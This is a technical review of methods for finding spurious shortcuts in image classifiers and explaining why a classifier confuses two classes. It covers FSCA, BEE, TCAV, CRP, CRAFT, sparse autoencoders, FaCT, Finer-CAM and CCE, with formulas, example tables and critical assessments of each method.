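It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and about 0.71 when neither logit responds to the other class's top images. It is higher if each class's top images lower the other's logit.

The second step measures the distance in meaning, using WordNet's tree of word senses. If $a$ is the most specific category that contains both classes, and depth counts the steps down from the root of the tree, then

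$$d_C(i,j) = 1 - \frac{2\,\text{depth}(a)}{\text{depth}(i) + \text{depth}(j)}$$

The two distances have different scales, so the third step replaces each with its percentile among all pairs, written $P_F$ and $P_C$. The contrast score is the difference:

$$\text{contrast}(i,j) = P_C(i,j) - P_F(i,j)$$

The table shows two class pairs with invented numbers. *DORA* found that the logits for "broom" and "safe" responded to the same images because of watermarks. It also found that the vectors for Siberian husky and Alaskan malamute, two similar sled dogs, were almost parallel.

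| | Broom and safe | Husky and malamute |
|---|---|---|
| Both logits on the first class's top images | (7, 3) | (8, 7) |
| Both logits on the second class's top images | (3, 8) | (7, 8) |
| Functional distance | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Functional percentile | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Depths of the two classes | 8 and 9 | 16 and 16 |
| Depth of the shared category | 5 | 15 |
| Distance in meaning | 0.41 | 0.06 |
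| Percentile in meaning | 0.400 | 0.002 |
| Contrast score | 0.390 | 0.001 |

The model treats the two dogs as far more alike than the broom and the safe, but only the broom and the safe get a high score.

### What the watermark test measured

To test FSCA, its developers needed class pairs already known to share a shortcut, so they used watermarks. Some ImageNet photographs contain Chinese characters, which earlier studies had linked to the class "carton". In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added seven random characters to each of 998 images and checked how well each class's logit separated the marked versions from the originals. Across 20 networks, Chinese characters raised the logits of classes unrelated to text, including "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits had weaker effects, mainly on classes where text is expected, such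 as "web site" and "book jacket".

FSCA's developers repeated this check on two networks from the mid-2010s. They kept the classes whose logit was higher for a random marked image than for a random unmarked one more than 90% of the time. GoogLeNet had 21 such classes, which form 210 pairs, and DenseNet-161 had 22, which form 231. The developers then kept only the 2.5% of pairs with the smallest functional distance and ranked them by contrast score.

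| Position in the ranking | Known pairs, GoogLeNet | Known pairs, DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 8 | 0 |
| 1,001 to 5,000 | 30 | 32 |
| 5,001 to 10,000 | 14 | 10 |
| Total in the top 10,000 | 52 of 210 (25%) | 42 of 231 (18%) |

Ten thousand pairs picked at random would include only four or five of the known ones, so the full procedure did about 12 times better than chance for GoogLeNet and 9 times better for DenseNet-161. Most of that improvement comes from the filter on functional distance, which keeps 2.5% of the 499,500 pairs, or about 12,500. The top 10,000 are 80% of those, so the contrast score could have improved on a random ordering by a factor of 1.25 at most, even if it had ranked all the known pairs that passed the filter in the top 10,000. The filter must therefore account for at least a tenfold improvement in GoogLeNet and a sevenfold one in DenseNet-161.

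The contrast score helps to order the pairs that pass the filter. For GoogLeNet, the first 5,000 pairs contain 38 known pairs and the next 5,000 contain 14. For DenseNet-161, the figures are 32 and 10. But the score helps less at the top of the list, where a person would start reading. The first 1,000 pairs include less than 4% of the known pairs for GoogLeNet and none for DenseNet-161.

The developers also found that known pairs had significantly higher contrast scores than other pairs in both networks. That comparison can't show what the taxonomy adds, because the score already includes functional distance. The significance test probably overstates the evidence, because the 210 pairs come from only 21 classes and are far from independent.

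The list of known watermark pairs may be incomplete, so some of the pairs counted as misses in the table could belong on it. Bykov and colleagues counted up to 285 sensitive classes in GoogLeNet under a broader definition, which included classes whose logit falls when the characters appear.

### What linked the top-ranked pairs

The developers next inspected 1,000 pairs from DenseNet-161 by hand, this time choosing those with the highest contrast scores among the functionally closest 1% (about 5,000 pairs). They attributed 32% of the links to objects that often appear together, 12.3% to shared backgrounds and 2.6% to artefacts such as watermarks. The inspection took about three hours, or 11 seconds per pair, and the developers acknowledge that a link rarely has a single cause, so the percentages are best read as a quick first sorting of possible shortcuts.

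Many of the other pairs shared a visible feature. Smoke-like plumes linked "geyser" with "steam locomotive" and "volcano" with "cannon". "Snow leopard" and "crossword puzzle" shared a black-and-white pattern. The developers regard these links as natural, although that is harder to accept for a cannon, which smokes only when fired, than for a geyser. The background links included snow behind snowmobiles, skis and shovels, and savannah behind zebras and impalas.

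The developers found an unexpected link between "diaper" and "rocking chair". Many of the training photographs of rocking chairs show children, usually without a visible diaper, and ImageNet has no class for children. When the developers pasted a picture of a child onto a photograph of a rocking chair, the model's prediction shifted towards "rocking chair". So the child counts as evidence for the chair, at least in the pictures they tried. They would have to repeat the test on many chairs to find out how large the effect is, and paste other objects to find out how specific it is to children.

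This pair had a contrast score of 0.35. Since it was among the functionally closest 1%, its distance in meaning must be at about the 35th percentile of all ImageNet pairs. A pair can therefore rank high without being especially distant in meaning, probably because few pairs that are close in the model are very distant in the taxonomy.

The pasted child also doesn't show that the model confuses rocking chairs with diapers. FSCA doesn't use the model's errors, and a child could raise both logits while the correct class still scores highest. There is better evidence of confusion for fishermen, who linked "reel" with two fish, "coho" and "barracouta". The model confidently predicted a fish for a picture of a fisherman with no fish in it.

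More accurate models seem to have fewer such links. Across 78 ImageNet classifiers, the logits of more accurate models responded less to other classes' top images. This doesn't necessarily mean they use fewer shortcuts, because a model that is better at telling two dog breeds apart would show the same pattern.

### Suspect concepts from a classifier's weights

FSCA finds pairs, but a person has to work out what each pair has in common. *WASP* (Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that names the suspected cue. The method, which the group renamed BEE in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2026), needs no misclassified images because it analyzes the weights of a classifier's final layer.

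BEE starts with a model such as CLIP, which turns images and phrases into vectors in the same space, so that the vector for "firefighter" lies near the vectors for photographs of firefighters. BEE leaves CLIP unchanged and trains one new layer on top of it, with a weight vector for each class. Each weight vector starts as CLIP's vector for the class name. Training then moves it towards whatever helps predict the class, which for "fire truck" may include firefighters.

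To name the cues, BEE generates captions for the training images and extracts short phrases from them. It removes phrases related to any class, using WordNet and sometimes a language model, and treats the rest as candidate shortcuts. On ImageNet, 368,170 candidates remained. For a class $k$ and a phrase $c$ with vector $v_c$, the score is

$$s_k(c) = w_k \cdot v_c - \min_{k'} \left(w_{k'} \cdot v_c\right)$$

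where $w_k$ is the class's weight vector after training. BEE ranks the phrases for each class by this score and cuts the list where the curve of scores bends most sharply.

The score measures drift less directly than the description suggests. It uses only the final weights, without subtracting the starting ones, so a phrase can score high because CLIP already placed it near the class name. For example, the top three phrases for "bald eagle" are, in order, "osprey flying", "osprey" and "row of american flags". The flags are a plausible shortcut, but an osprey is another bird of prey that looks like an eagle. The filter doesn't remove it because ImageNet has no osprey class, and in WordNet an osprey is neither a kind of bald eagle nor a category that contains one. Păduraru and colleagues say their experiments did not show class-related concepts passing the filter at scale, but this list shows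 that some do.

In one of several tests, the researchers added BEE's phrases to the text prompts that CLIP uses to classify images without further training. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 35.2% to 50.3%. Phrases from an earlier method that relies on misclassified images raised it to 48.1%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, BEE's phrases produced a gain of only 0.3 percentage points.

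In a harder test, Păduraru and colleagues removed every counterexample from the training data, so all the waterbirds were on water and all the landbirds on land. They then added a penalty that pushed the two classes' weights to be equally similar to each suspected concept. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.2% with ordinary training to 57.9%. Using random phrases that had passed the filter gave 46.6%, so most of the gain came from choosing the right phrases. But on CelebA, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

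For ImageNet, the researchers generated pictures of one class together with a concept that BEE had linked to another. For example, BEE linked "shrimp and pasta" to "American lobster". The classifier trained on CLIP was right on 99.8% of the pictures that showed a Bernese mountain dog alone, but on only 10.6% of those that also showed shrimp and pasta. It predicted "American lobster" for 37.2% of the pictures with the food and other wrong classes for the remaining 52.2%, so part of the drop may come from having any second object in the picture.

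The fire truck evidence is more specific but comes from a much smaller sample. Another image generator produced 20 pictures, each showing a peafowl and a firefighter. The classifier labeled 10 correctly and called the other 10 fire trucks. It was correct on all 20 pictures of a peafowl alone.

The researchers also showed the larger set of generated pictures to standard ImageNet classifiers that had been trained separately from CLIP.

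| Classifier | Peafowl alone | Peafowl with firemen | Dog alone | Dog with shrimp and pasta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100.0% | 4.6% | 96.2% | 23.3% |
| ResNet-50, original weights | 100.0% | 30.1% | 73.9% | 54.5% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 100.0% | 80.1% | 99.7% | 88.4% |
| ViT-L/16, original weights | 100.0% | 55.9% | 95.3% | 76.0% |
| ViT-H/14, with extra pretraining | 100.0% | 99.4% | 98.5% | 86.4% |

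The concepts harm many models, but by widely varying amounts. Better training reduced the drop that firemen caused in a ResNet-50 from about 70 points to 20, and the largest model in the table was hardly affected by them. BEE's list is therefore mainly a guide to what the training data makes a model more likely to learn, and an engineer still has to check whether a particular classifier learned it.

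### Why a shortcut between lookalikes can escape

Neither method suits the pairs that models confuse most often. For FSCA, this follows from the formula. A percentile can't be negative, so

$$\text{contrast}(i,j) \le P_C(i,j)$$

and a pair among the closest 1% in meaning can never score above 0.01, however similarly the model treats the two classes. Suppose that a model tells huskies from malamutes mostly by background. The pair would still rank far below diapers and rocking chairs. FSCA therefore shares the blind spot of Peychev and colleagues' program. It did pick up one pair of cats, "tiger" and "tiger cat", but there the cause was tigers with the wrong label.

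Ranking the close pairs separately would avoid the limit on the score, but it wouldn't distinguish shortcuts from genuine features. The functional distance is small whenever two logits respond to the same images, whether they respond to a muzzle or to snow. In *DORA*, the husky logit was also high for some snowy scenes, which the researchers flagged as a possible shortcut. We can't tell from the almost parallel vectors for husky and malamute how much of the similarity comes from the snow and how much from the dogs.

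A shortcut that causes confusion may not make the two logits more alike. In the invented example of the husky in snow, the snow raised only the wolf logit. FSCA is best at finding cues that both classes use, but the cue behind a confusion often favours only one of them.

BEE is limited in a different way because it looks only for cues unrelated to any class. With 1,000 classes, that rules out many cues. "Alp" is an ImageNet class, and WordNet lists it as a kind of mountain, so BEE's rules treat the word "mountain" as class-related. BEE therefore could not name a mountain background as the reason for confusing two animals, even though FSCA found such a background linking "marmot" to "mountain bike". Păduraru and colleagues also note that captions miss details and that CLIP's vectors can lose fine pixel-level cues. For either reason, BEE could miss a slight difference in image quality between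 photographs of two similar ferrets.

The score also depends on which class is used for comparison. Suppose "snow" has a similarity of 0.40 to "snowmobile", 0.30 to "wolf" and 0.25 to "husky", and the lowest value for any class is 0.02. The published formula subtracts that lowest value, giving 0.28 for wolf and 0.23 for husky, so snow looks suspicious for both. The developers' web explanation, bit-ml's *bee aware of spuriousness*, instead subtracts the highest similarity among the other classes, giving −0.10 for wolf and −0.15 for husky, so snow looks harmless for both. Neither version compares wolf directly with husky.

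Other automatic methods have related problems with lookalikes. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps the connections between concepts inside a vision transformer and flags concepts that the model relies on for a class but that rarely appear with it in unbiased images. This test could miss snow as a shortcut for wolves, because wolves often do stand in snow. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) scores how much a prediction depends on parts of the image outside a box drawn around the object. After inspecting several hundred images, many with high scores, the researchers listed similarity between classes and badly drawn boxes among the causes of high scores. A high score for two similar snakes could therefore come from their resemblance rather than from a shortcut.

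*Identifying Spurious Correlations Using Counterfactual Alignment* alters an image to change one classifier's output, then checks whether the altered image also changes another's, so it doesn't need the taxonomy. The researchers tested it on face attributes and waterbirds, and on correlations they had planted. In principle, it could compare two lookalike classes, but as with any controlled edit, someone has to check that the alteration changed the snow but not the dog.

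An engineer who already has a confused pair doesn't need to search for one, and can adapt BEE's published score to compare the two classes directly. The subtracted minimum is the same for both, so it cancels:

$$s_A(c) - s_B(c) = (w_A - w_B) \cdot v_c$$

In the example, the difference for snow is 0.28 − 0.23 = 0.05 in favour of "wolf". The phrase's vector would push the margin of the classifier trained on CLIP in the same direction. Ranking phrases by this difference would bring up cues that favour one class, including genuine features such as eye colour if the filter had not removed them. The engineer would still have to decide which cues are features of the animals, and measure whether the original classifier uses the cues on the photographs it gets wrong.

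## What can concept attribution say about a confused pair?

To explain why a classifier called a particular husky a wolf, an engineer has to measure how far each cue in the photograph moved the margin. Concept attribution breaks the network's internal numbers down into concepts, which are patterns a person can recognise and name, and calculates how much each concept adds to or subtracts from a class's logit. Heat maps, the most familiar kind of explanation, show only where in the picture the evidence lies. If a map is bright over a bird's head, the evidence could be the head's colour, its shape or the eye.

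### Four ways to find and score concepts

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method for engineers who already have a concept in mind, such as stripes. It is known as TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". The engineer collects pictures of striped things (30 were enough in one of the group's tests) and a set of random pictures. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets using the network's activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces. The direction perpendicular to the boundary between the sets is the concept vector $v$. The sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept in image $x$ is the rate at which the logit rises as the activations $a(x)$ move in that direction:

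$$S_k(x) = \nabla f_k(a(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this number is positive. Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with about 500 random sets and discard the concept if its scores do not differ significantly from 0.5.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested TCAV on networks trained on pictures with captions written into them. Testing each network on pictures without captions showed roughly how much it had relied on the captions. All the networks relied mainly on the picture itself for cabs, but for cucumbers the balance between picture and caption depended on how often the captions had been right. The TCAV scores showed the same pattern for both classes.

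However, a wolf logit can be very sensitive to snow in a photograph that has none, so high sensitivity doesn't show that snow contributed to the logit. The score also ignores the size of each sensitivity. At the layer just before the logits, the sensitivity is $w_k \cdot v$ for every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) treats a network's channels, which are the pattern detectors in each layer, as concepts, so nobody has to supply examples of them. Its method, CRP, starts from a class's logit and works backwards, dividing the score at each layer among the units that produced it. Following only the share that passes through one channel shows which pixels the channel used, and adding up that share gives the channel's contribution. A person then names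 the channel by looking at the pictures in which it contributed most to the class. These can differ from the pictures that activate it most, because a strong activation may have little effect on the prediction.

An ordinary heat map for a photograph of a northern flicker (a spotted woodpecker) highlighted the head. CRP found channels for a red spot and black eyes there, but the largest contribution came from a dotted texture on the body. CRP works best when each channel represents one recognisable pattern, but channels often don't.

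CRAFT, a method by Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), looks for patterns that may be spread over several channels. As the overview *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes, it cuts the network into two parts at a layer whose activations are never negative. CRAFT then approximates the table of activations $A$ from many images as a product of two smaller tables:

$$A \approx UV, \qquad U \ge 0,\; V \ge 0$$

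Each row of $V$ is a concept, and $U$ records how much of each concept is present. Repeating the step can split a concept into finer ones. CRAFT scores concepts with Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in a logit comes from varying each concept at random. A share of variation can't be negative, so the index shows how strongly a concept affects the logit but not whether the concept raises or lowers it.

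In one of Fel and colleagues' examples, a ResNet-50 classified an astronaut on the Moon as a "shovel". The two most influential concepts were "dirt", which is common in shovel pictures, and "ski pants", which people often wear to clear snow. Fel and colleagues note that the network had probably never seen an astronaut's trousers in training. The attribution is therefore consistent with both a shortcut, in which the network treats dirt and winter clothing as evidence of a shovel, and a lack of informative training examples.

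Sparse autoencoders also look for patterns that cut across channels. They are small networks that learn to rebuild each list of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on a classifier of 70 aircraft families. The classifier describes each of 49 positions in a picture with 768 numbers, $x$, which the autoencoder turns into 8,192 features, $z$, and back into an approximation, $\hat x$. Training minimises

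$$\text{mean squared error}(\hat x, x) + 0.01 \times \text{mean}(|z|)$$

The second term keeps most features at or near zero. Sharma named each feature by looking at the 50 image patches that activated it most. One feature responded mainly to the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s, and another to the windows of business jets. The names are approximate, since the landing-gear feature also responded to engines.

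### Why both classes need the same concepts

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a confused pair in medicine. A model that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4 often graded level 1 cases as level 2. A type of aneurysm more typical of level 2 had a fairly high TCAV score for level 1, and the doctor they consulted wanted the model to give it less weight for level 1. But a high score means that the aneurysms tend to raise the level 1 logit, which by itself makes the mistake less likely. The aneurysms can explain the mistake only if they raise the level 2 logit by more, so one has to measure the concept's effect on both classes.

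CRAFT makes this comparison difficult because it extracts a separate set of concepts for each class. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used it to examine a basketball photograph that a classifier had mistaken for volleyball. Both classes had a concept that looked like a floor, but nothing linked the two. Because they come from separate factorisations, they may stand for different patterns, such as varnished wood and painted lines, so subtracting one score from the other would mean little.

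*ConceptExplainer*, a tool built by Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), groups similar concepts from different classes afterwards. It found "white fur" in both the white wolf and the Samoyed, a white sled dog. Huang and colleagues suggest that such overlaps can reveal why a model confuses two classes. The white fur may well explain why both logits are high, but finding it in both classes doesn't show which logit it raises more. They also mention a snowy background as a possible reason for calling a Samoyed a wolf, and the same question applies to the snow.

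CRP's channels and the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on all the classes are the same whichever logit the engineer explains, so they avoid the matching problem.

### Splitting the margin into concepts

With a common set of concepts, the engineer can split the margin exactly as the first part of this reference split it into features. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of features just before the final layer. Suppose the concepts rebuild it as

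$$\phi(x) = \sum_c u_c(x)\,v_c + r(x)$$

where $v_c$ is the vector for concept $c$, $u_c(x)$ is how strongly the concept is present, and $r(x)$ is whatever the concepts leave out. Each logit is $w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k$, so concept $c$ contributes $u_c(x)\,(w_k \cdot v_c)$ to class $k$. Subtracting one logit from the other gives

$$f_A(x) - f_B(x) = \sum_c u_c(x)\,(w_A - w_B)\cdot v_c \;+\; (w_A - w_B)\cdot r(x) \;+\; (b_A - b_B)$$

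A concept that adds the same amount to both logits, like the husky's muzzle, cancels out of their difference. The remainder $r(x)$ also needs checking. Sharma's autoencoder preserved 99.8% of the variation in the activations, but even a small remainder can matter if it lies in the direction that separates the two classes.

This invented example applies the calculation to two basketball photographs that a model classified as volleyball. The margin is the basketball logit minus the volleyball logit, and the constants and the remainder are zero. The second column gives the average effects in basketball photographs the model classifies correctly.

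| Concept | Correct photos: effect on the margin | Photo 1: basketball and volleyball logits | Photo 1: effect on the margin | Photo 2: basketball and volleyball logits | Photo 2: effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0 | 2.0 and 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 and 2.0 | 0 |
| Jerseys | +0.2 | 1.2 and 1.0 | +0.2 | 1.2 and 1.0 | +0.2 |
| Raised arms | −0.3 | 0.6 and 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.6 and 0.9 | −0.3 |
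| Hoop | +1.7 | 0.3 and 0 | +0.3 | 1.8 and 0.1 | +1.7 |
| Indoor court | −0.6 | 0.7 and 1.3 | −0.6 | 1.2 and 3.2 | −2.0 |
| Total | +1.0 | 4.8 and 5.2 | −0.4 | 6.8 and 7.2 | −0.4 |

The ball makes the largest contribution to the basketball logit in both photographs, but has no effect on either mistake. Both margins are −0.4, in photo 1 because the hoop adds 1.4 less than usual, and in photo 2 because the indoor court subtracts 1.4 more than usual.

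The comparison with correctly classified photographs matters most for photo 1. The indoor court is its most negative concept, but it has the same effect in the photographs that the model gets right. Without the comparison, a reader might blame the background for the mistake. Even so, removing the court's −0.6 would raise the margin to +0.2 and correct the prediction. The model is biased towards volleyball on indoor courts, and a clear hoop normally outweighs that bias. Either reducing the bias or improving how the model detects the hoop could therefore correct the mistake, but the decomposition doesn't show which is better.

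| Pattern | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A concept helps both classes equally (the ball) | A shared feature that does not decide this mistake | Whether the concept is too coarse to capture a real difference, such as the colour and seams of the ball |
| A concept that usually helps the right class is weak (the hoop) | A detail missing from the picture, or too few training examples that look like this one | Whether the hoop is out of sight or the model failed to detect it |
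| A background concept favours the wrong class more than usual (the court) | A shortcut | Whether the concept really stands for the court, and whether changing the court would change the prediction |
| Many small differences add up to the mistake | Two classes that look alike to the model | Whether the method has split one important cue into many small pieces |

Looking at photo 1 settles part of the uncertainty about the hoop by showing whether it is in the frame. If the hoop is visible from an unusual angle, more photographs from such angles may help. If it is outside the frame, the model has to rely on the ball, and its concept of a ball doesn't distinguish the two sports. In that case, the hoop may be a shortcut, because a model that relies on it will fail on a photograph of a ball on a shelf. A model can therefore make a mistake because a shortcut is missing, and the decomposition will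 then show a weak cue for the right class rather than a strong one for the wrong class.

The last row of the table describes a common difficulty. Sharma took eight recognisable features and, for each, the 50 patches that activated it most. Setting a feature to zero across the whole image lowered the margin between the true class and its strongest rival by only 0.113 on average, and never changed the prediction. Blurring the patch and its immediate surroundings lowered the margin by 4.9 and changed 22.0% of predictions. Blurring a random area of the same size lowered it by 1.1 and changed 4.5%. The patches contained important evidence, but no single feature accounted for much of it. An engineer may therefore have to add up the contributions of several related features before ruling out a cue.

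### A real basketball photograph

In an ordinary network, a decomposition at an earlier layer is only approximate, because later layers don't simply add up what they receive. FaCT, the model that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built, makes the sum exact at any layer. It uses B-cos layers, which have no added constants and whose output is always a weighted sum of their input, although the weights change with the image. It also places a sparse autoencoder inside the network and passes on only the rebuilt activations, so the prediction can't depend on anything the concepts leave out. The logit for class $k$ is then

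$$f_k = \sum_c \sum_p W_{k,c,p}\,U_{c,p}$$

where $U_{c,p}$ is the strength of concept $c$ at position $p$ and $W_{k,c,p}$ is its weight for that image. On ImageNet, adding the autoencoder lowered accuracy by less than 3%. The dictionary is large, with 16,384 concepts in the version used for the basketball photograph, of which at most 16 are active at each position.

The researchers traced the volleyball and basketball logits for the photograph that FaCT had mistaken for volleyball. Four of the concepts they show contributed to both classes: a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and limbs. Another concept contributed only to volleyball, and another only to basketball. An automatic naming tool labelled these two "volleyball" and "basketball", but it called the shirt concept "rugby" and the limbs "flexible", so a person would still have to look at the example pictures.

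Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe the four shared concepts as the confounding factors in the mistake. These concepts explain why both logits were high. Whether they also helped volleyball score higher than basketball depends on how much each one added to the two logits. The researchers reported contributions as percentages of each logit's positive total, and percentages of different totals can't be subtracted. For example, if the ball supplied 10% of a positive total of 20 for basketball and 10% of 25 for volleyball, it would appear equally important to both but move the margin by 0.5 towards volleyball. The six concepts also came from the top 12 for each logit, so the analysis may have left out smaller ones that decided the prediction.

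The decision could therefore depend on the concept found only in the volleyball logit, on a shared concept with unequal effects, or on several concepts together. The raw contributions in FaCT's formula add up exactly, so they can be used to find out which. But they don't predict what would happen if a concept were removed. Removing the ball would also change the weights on the jerseys and limbs, because those weights depend on the image.

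FaCT also explains only its own predictions, so an engineer with a conventional ResNet-50 would have to replace it or use an approximate method. Studying the mistake in FaCT instead could be misleading, because networks trained on the same images can use different cues, as their varied responses to the peafowl and firemen pictures showed.

### Mapping the difference between two classes

Heat maps become more useful for a confused pair if they explain the margin instead of a single logit. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, made this change to Grad-CAM and two similar methods. Grad-CAM gives each channel a weight $\alpha_j^A$, which measures how strongly it raises the logit for class A, and adds up the channels' activation maps $M_j$ using those weights. Finer-CAM subtracts the corresponding weight for a similar class B:

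$$\text{map} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_j \left(\alpha_j^A - \gamma\,\alpha_j^B\right) M_j\Big)$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. The main example compares a blue grosbeak with a grandala, two blue birds that differ mainly in their wings. Grad-CAM produced almost the same map for both classes, centred on the body. With the grandala's weights subtracted, the grosbeak's map highlighted the wings.

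To measure the improvement, Zhang and colleagues masked the brightest 5% of each map's pixels and compared the loss of confidence in the two classes:

$$\text{relative drop} = (p_A - p_A^*) - (p_B - p_B^*)$$

Here $p$ is the probability before masking and $p^*$ is the probability after. They also calculated the share of each map's brightness that fell inside a box drawn around the object. Their networks used CLIP features and a newly trained final layer.

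| Dataset | Relative drop, Grad-CAM | Relative drop, Finer-CAM | Brightness on the object, Grad-CAM | Brightness on the object, Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 0.174 | 0.192 | Not measured | Not measured |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 0.101 | 0.112 | 58.2% | 62.9% |
| Cars | 0.055 | 0.060 | 56.1% | 56.5% |

The gains in relative drop are consistent but modest, at about 10% of the original values. The measure also favours Finer-CAM, since both use the difference between two similar classes. On an older test that measures only the target class, the methods scored almost the same.

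The share of a map's brightness that falls on the object is a poor test for finding shortcuts. If a model really does use snow to separate wolves from huskies, an accurate map should be bright over the snow, and so would score poorly on this test. Zhang and colleagues present the darker backgrounds in Finer-CAM's maps as a reduction in noise. This is reasonable for a beach that raises both classes' logits equally, because its effect cancels out of the difference between them. But a background that raises one logit more than the other should stay visible in the map.

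The published settings need adjusting for a confused pair. By default, $\gamma$ is 0.6 and the map averages comparisons with the three most similar classes. In the earlier husky example, the pointed muzzle had a weight of 2.0 for both classes, so it would keep a weight of $2.0 - 0.6 \times 2.0 = 0.8$ and still show up. With $\gamma = 1$ it disappears, as it does from the margin. The comparison should also use only the other class in the pair. On Birds-525, comparing the target with the model's second choice gave a relative drop of 0.198, while comparing it with the fourth choice gave 0.174, no better than Grad-CAM. Finally, the formula keeps only positive values, so the wolf must be class A to show what made a husky look like a wolf; with the husky as class A, the map shows only the evidence for the right answer.

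Even a good map of the margin doesn't identify the cue, so Zhang and colleagues compared some of their maps with maps that CLIP produced for written attributes, such as a crest or a blue head. In two examples, the classifier's map matched a known difference between the species. A mismatch would be harder to interpret because, they note, it could mean either that the classifier relies on something else or that the list of attributes is incomplete.

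### What change would correct the mistake?

Another approach is to search for a change in concepts that would make the model give the right answer. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) introduced a method for this, CCE, which uses a bank of concept vectors learned in the same way as TCAV's. The researchers kept 168 concepts, including snow, water, beds and greenness. For a misclassified image $x$ with the true label $y$, CCE looks for an amount $w_i$ of each concept $\tilde c_i$ that minimises

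$$\text{loss}\Big(y,\; t\big(b(x) + \textstyle\sum_i w_i \tilde c_i\big)\Big) + \alpha \lVert w\rVert_1 + \beta \lVert w\rVert_2$$

where $b$ is the part of the network that produces the features and $t$ the part that turns them into a prediction. The last two terms favour solutions that change only a few concepts. CCE also rules out impossible changes. It can't add snow to a picture that already has it, remove snow from one that has none, or add more than the reference pictures contain. A large positive score for snow means that adding snow would help to correct the mistake, and a large negative score means that removing it would.

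The researchers tested CCE on 20 models with planted shortcuts. Each model learned to recognise five animals from 750 images, in which one animal always appeared with the same cue, such as dogs with snow. The model trained on dogs in snow recognised 76% of dogs in snow but only 12% of dogs without it. The researchers then ran CCE on 50 misclassified images per model that lacked the planted cue. CCE ranked the cue among its top three concepts for 95% of these images on average, compared with 2% for concepts picked at random. In most scenarios, CCE could still find the cue when only about a fifth of the class's training images contained it.

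Models trained without the planted shortcuts are a more useful comparison. The summary gives a rate of 4% for these controls, although the individual results average about 7%. The rate was zero for most cues, but for birds, CCE put water in the top three for 66% of the images, against 96% with the shortcut. If an engineer initially thinks a water shortcut is as likely as not, finding water in the top three would raise that probability only to $0.96/(0.96 + 0.66)$, or 59%. For dogs and snow, the rates were 100% with the shortcut and zero without it, so finding snow in the top three would be strong evidence. An engineer can therefore judge how much weight to give CCE's result by also running it on a comparable model without the suspected shortcut.

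CCE can only find concepts that are in its concept bank. When the researchers removed "snow" from the bank, the highest-ranked concepts for the dogs were "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight". An engineer might guess snow from "mountain", but could just as easily look for a problem with vehicles.

CCE also gives the same kind of answer for different causes of error. The researchers gradually turned photographs of Granny Smith apples grey until the model misclassified them, and the score for greenness generally rose. Green is a class feature of these apples, so the high score didn't indicate a shortcut. In another test, a model trained to detect collapsed lungs only on frontal X-rays misclassified 150 images taken from the side. CCE gave "lateral view" the most negative score in all 150. The likely cause was the lack of side views in the training data.

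The results for a skin-disease classifier were similar. Its data for allergic contact dermatitis included 259 images of the lightest skin types, 137 of intermediate ones and only 24 of dark skin. CCE listed dark skin among the three most negative concepts for 23 of the 24 dark-skinned cases that the model got wrong. The model may have learned to associate light skin with the disease, or may not have learned what the disease looks like on dark skin. CCE's suggestion to "remove" dark skin fits both explanations and is useful only for showing which images the training set needs.

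CCE is useful for a confused pair because it looks for a change that reverses the prediction. However, it changes the network's features rather than the photograph. Adding a snow vector may also add other properties that distinguished the snowy reference pictures, so confirming that snow is the cue requires testing the classifier on an edited photograph.

### Why good and poor checkpoints are a weak comparison

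In *Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification*, Amjad, Seitz and colleagues (2026) examined how concepts differ between models that often confuse classes and models that rarely do. They trained two older networks, ResNet50 and VGG-16, on the 20 most common labels in COCO, a collection of pictures of everyday scenes that can each have several labels. For each network, they applied CRAFT and CRP to a good and a poor checkpoint, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training.

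Their main measure, distinctiveness, is one minus the cosine similarity of two concept vectors, so it is 0 for vectors that point the same way and higher for concepts that overlap less. The results for the label "person" under CRAFT were as follows:

| Network and checkpoint | Accuracy over all labels | Concept distinctiveness for "person" | Confusion score for "person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, good | 82.9% | 0.76 | 0.09 |
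| ResNet50, poor | 58.2% | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| VGG-16, good | 84.3% | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| VGG-16, poor | 52.9% | 0.43 | 0.28 |

Both networks show more confusion when their concepts are less distinct. Amjad and colleagues conclude that a model without clear boundaries between concepts relies more on misleading context. But the poor checkpoints are less accurate overall, and a badly trained network could have both overlapping concepts and many errors without relying on any particular background. Isolating the effect of bias would require models with similar overall accuracy whose training images differ in how often people appear with cars, for example. Distinctiveness also doesn't show why two classes share a concept, which could be because both have wheels or because both usually appear on roads.

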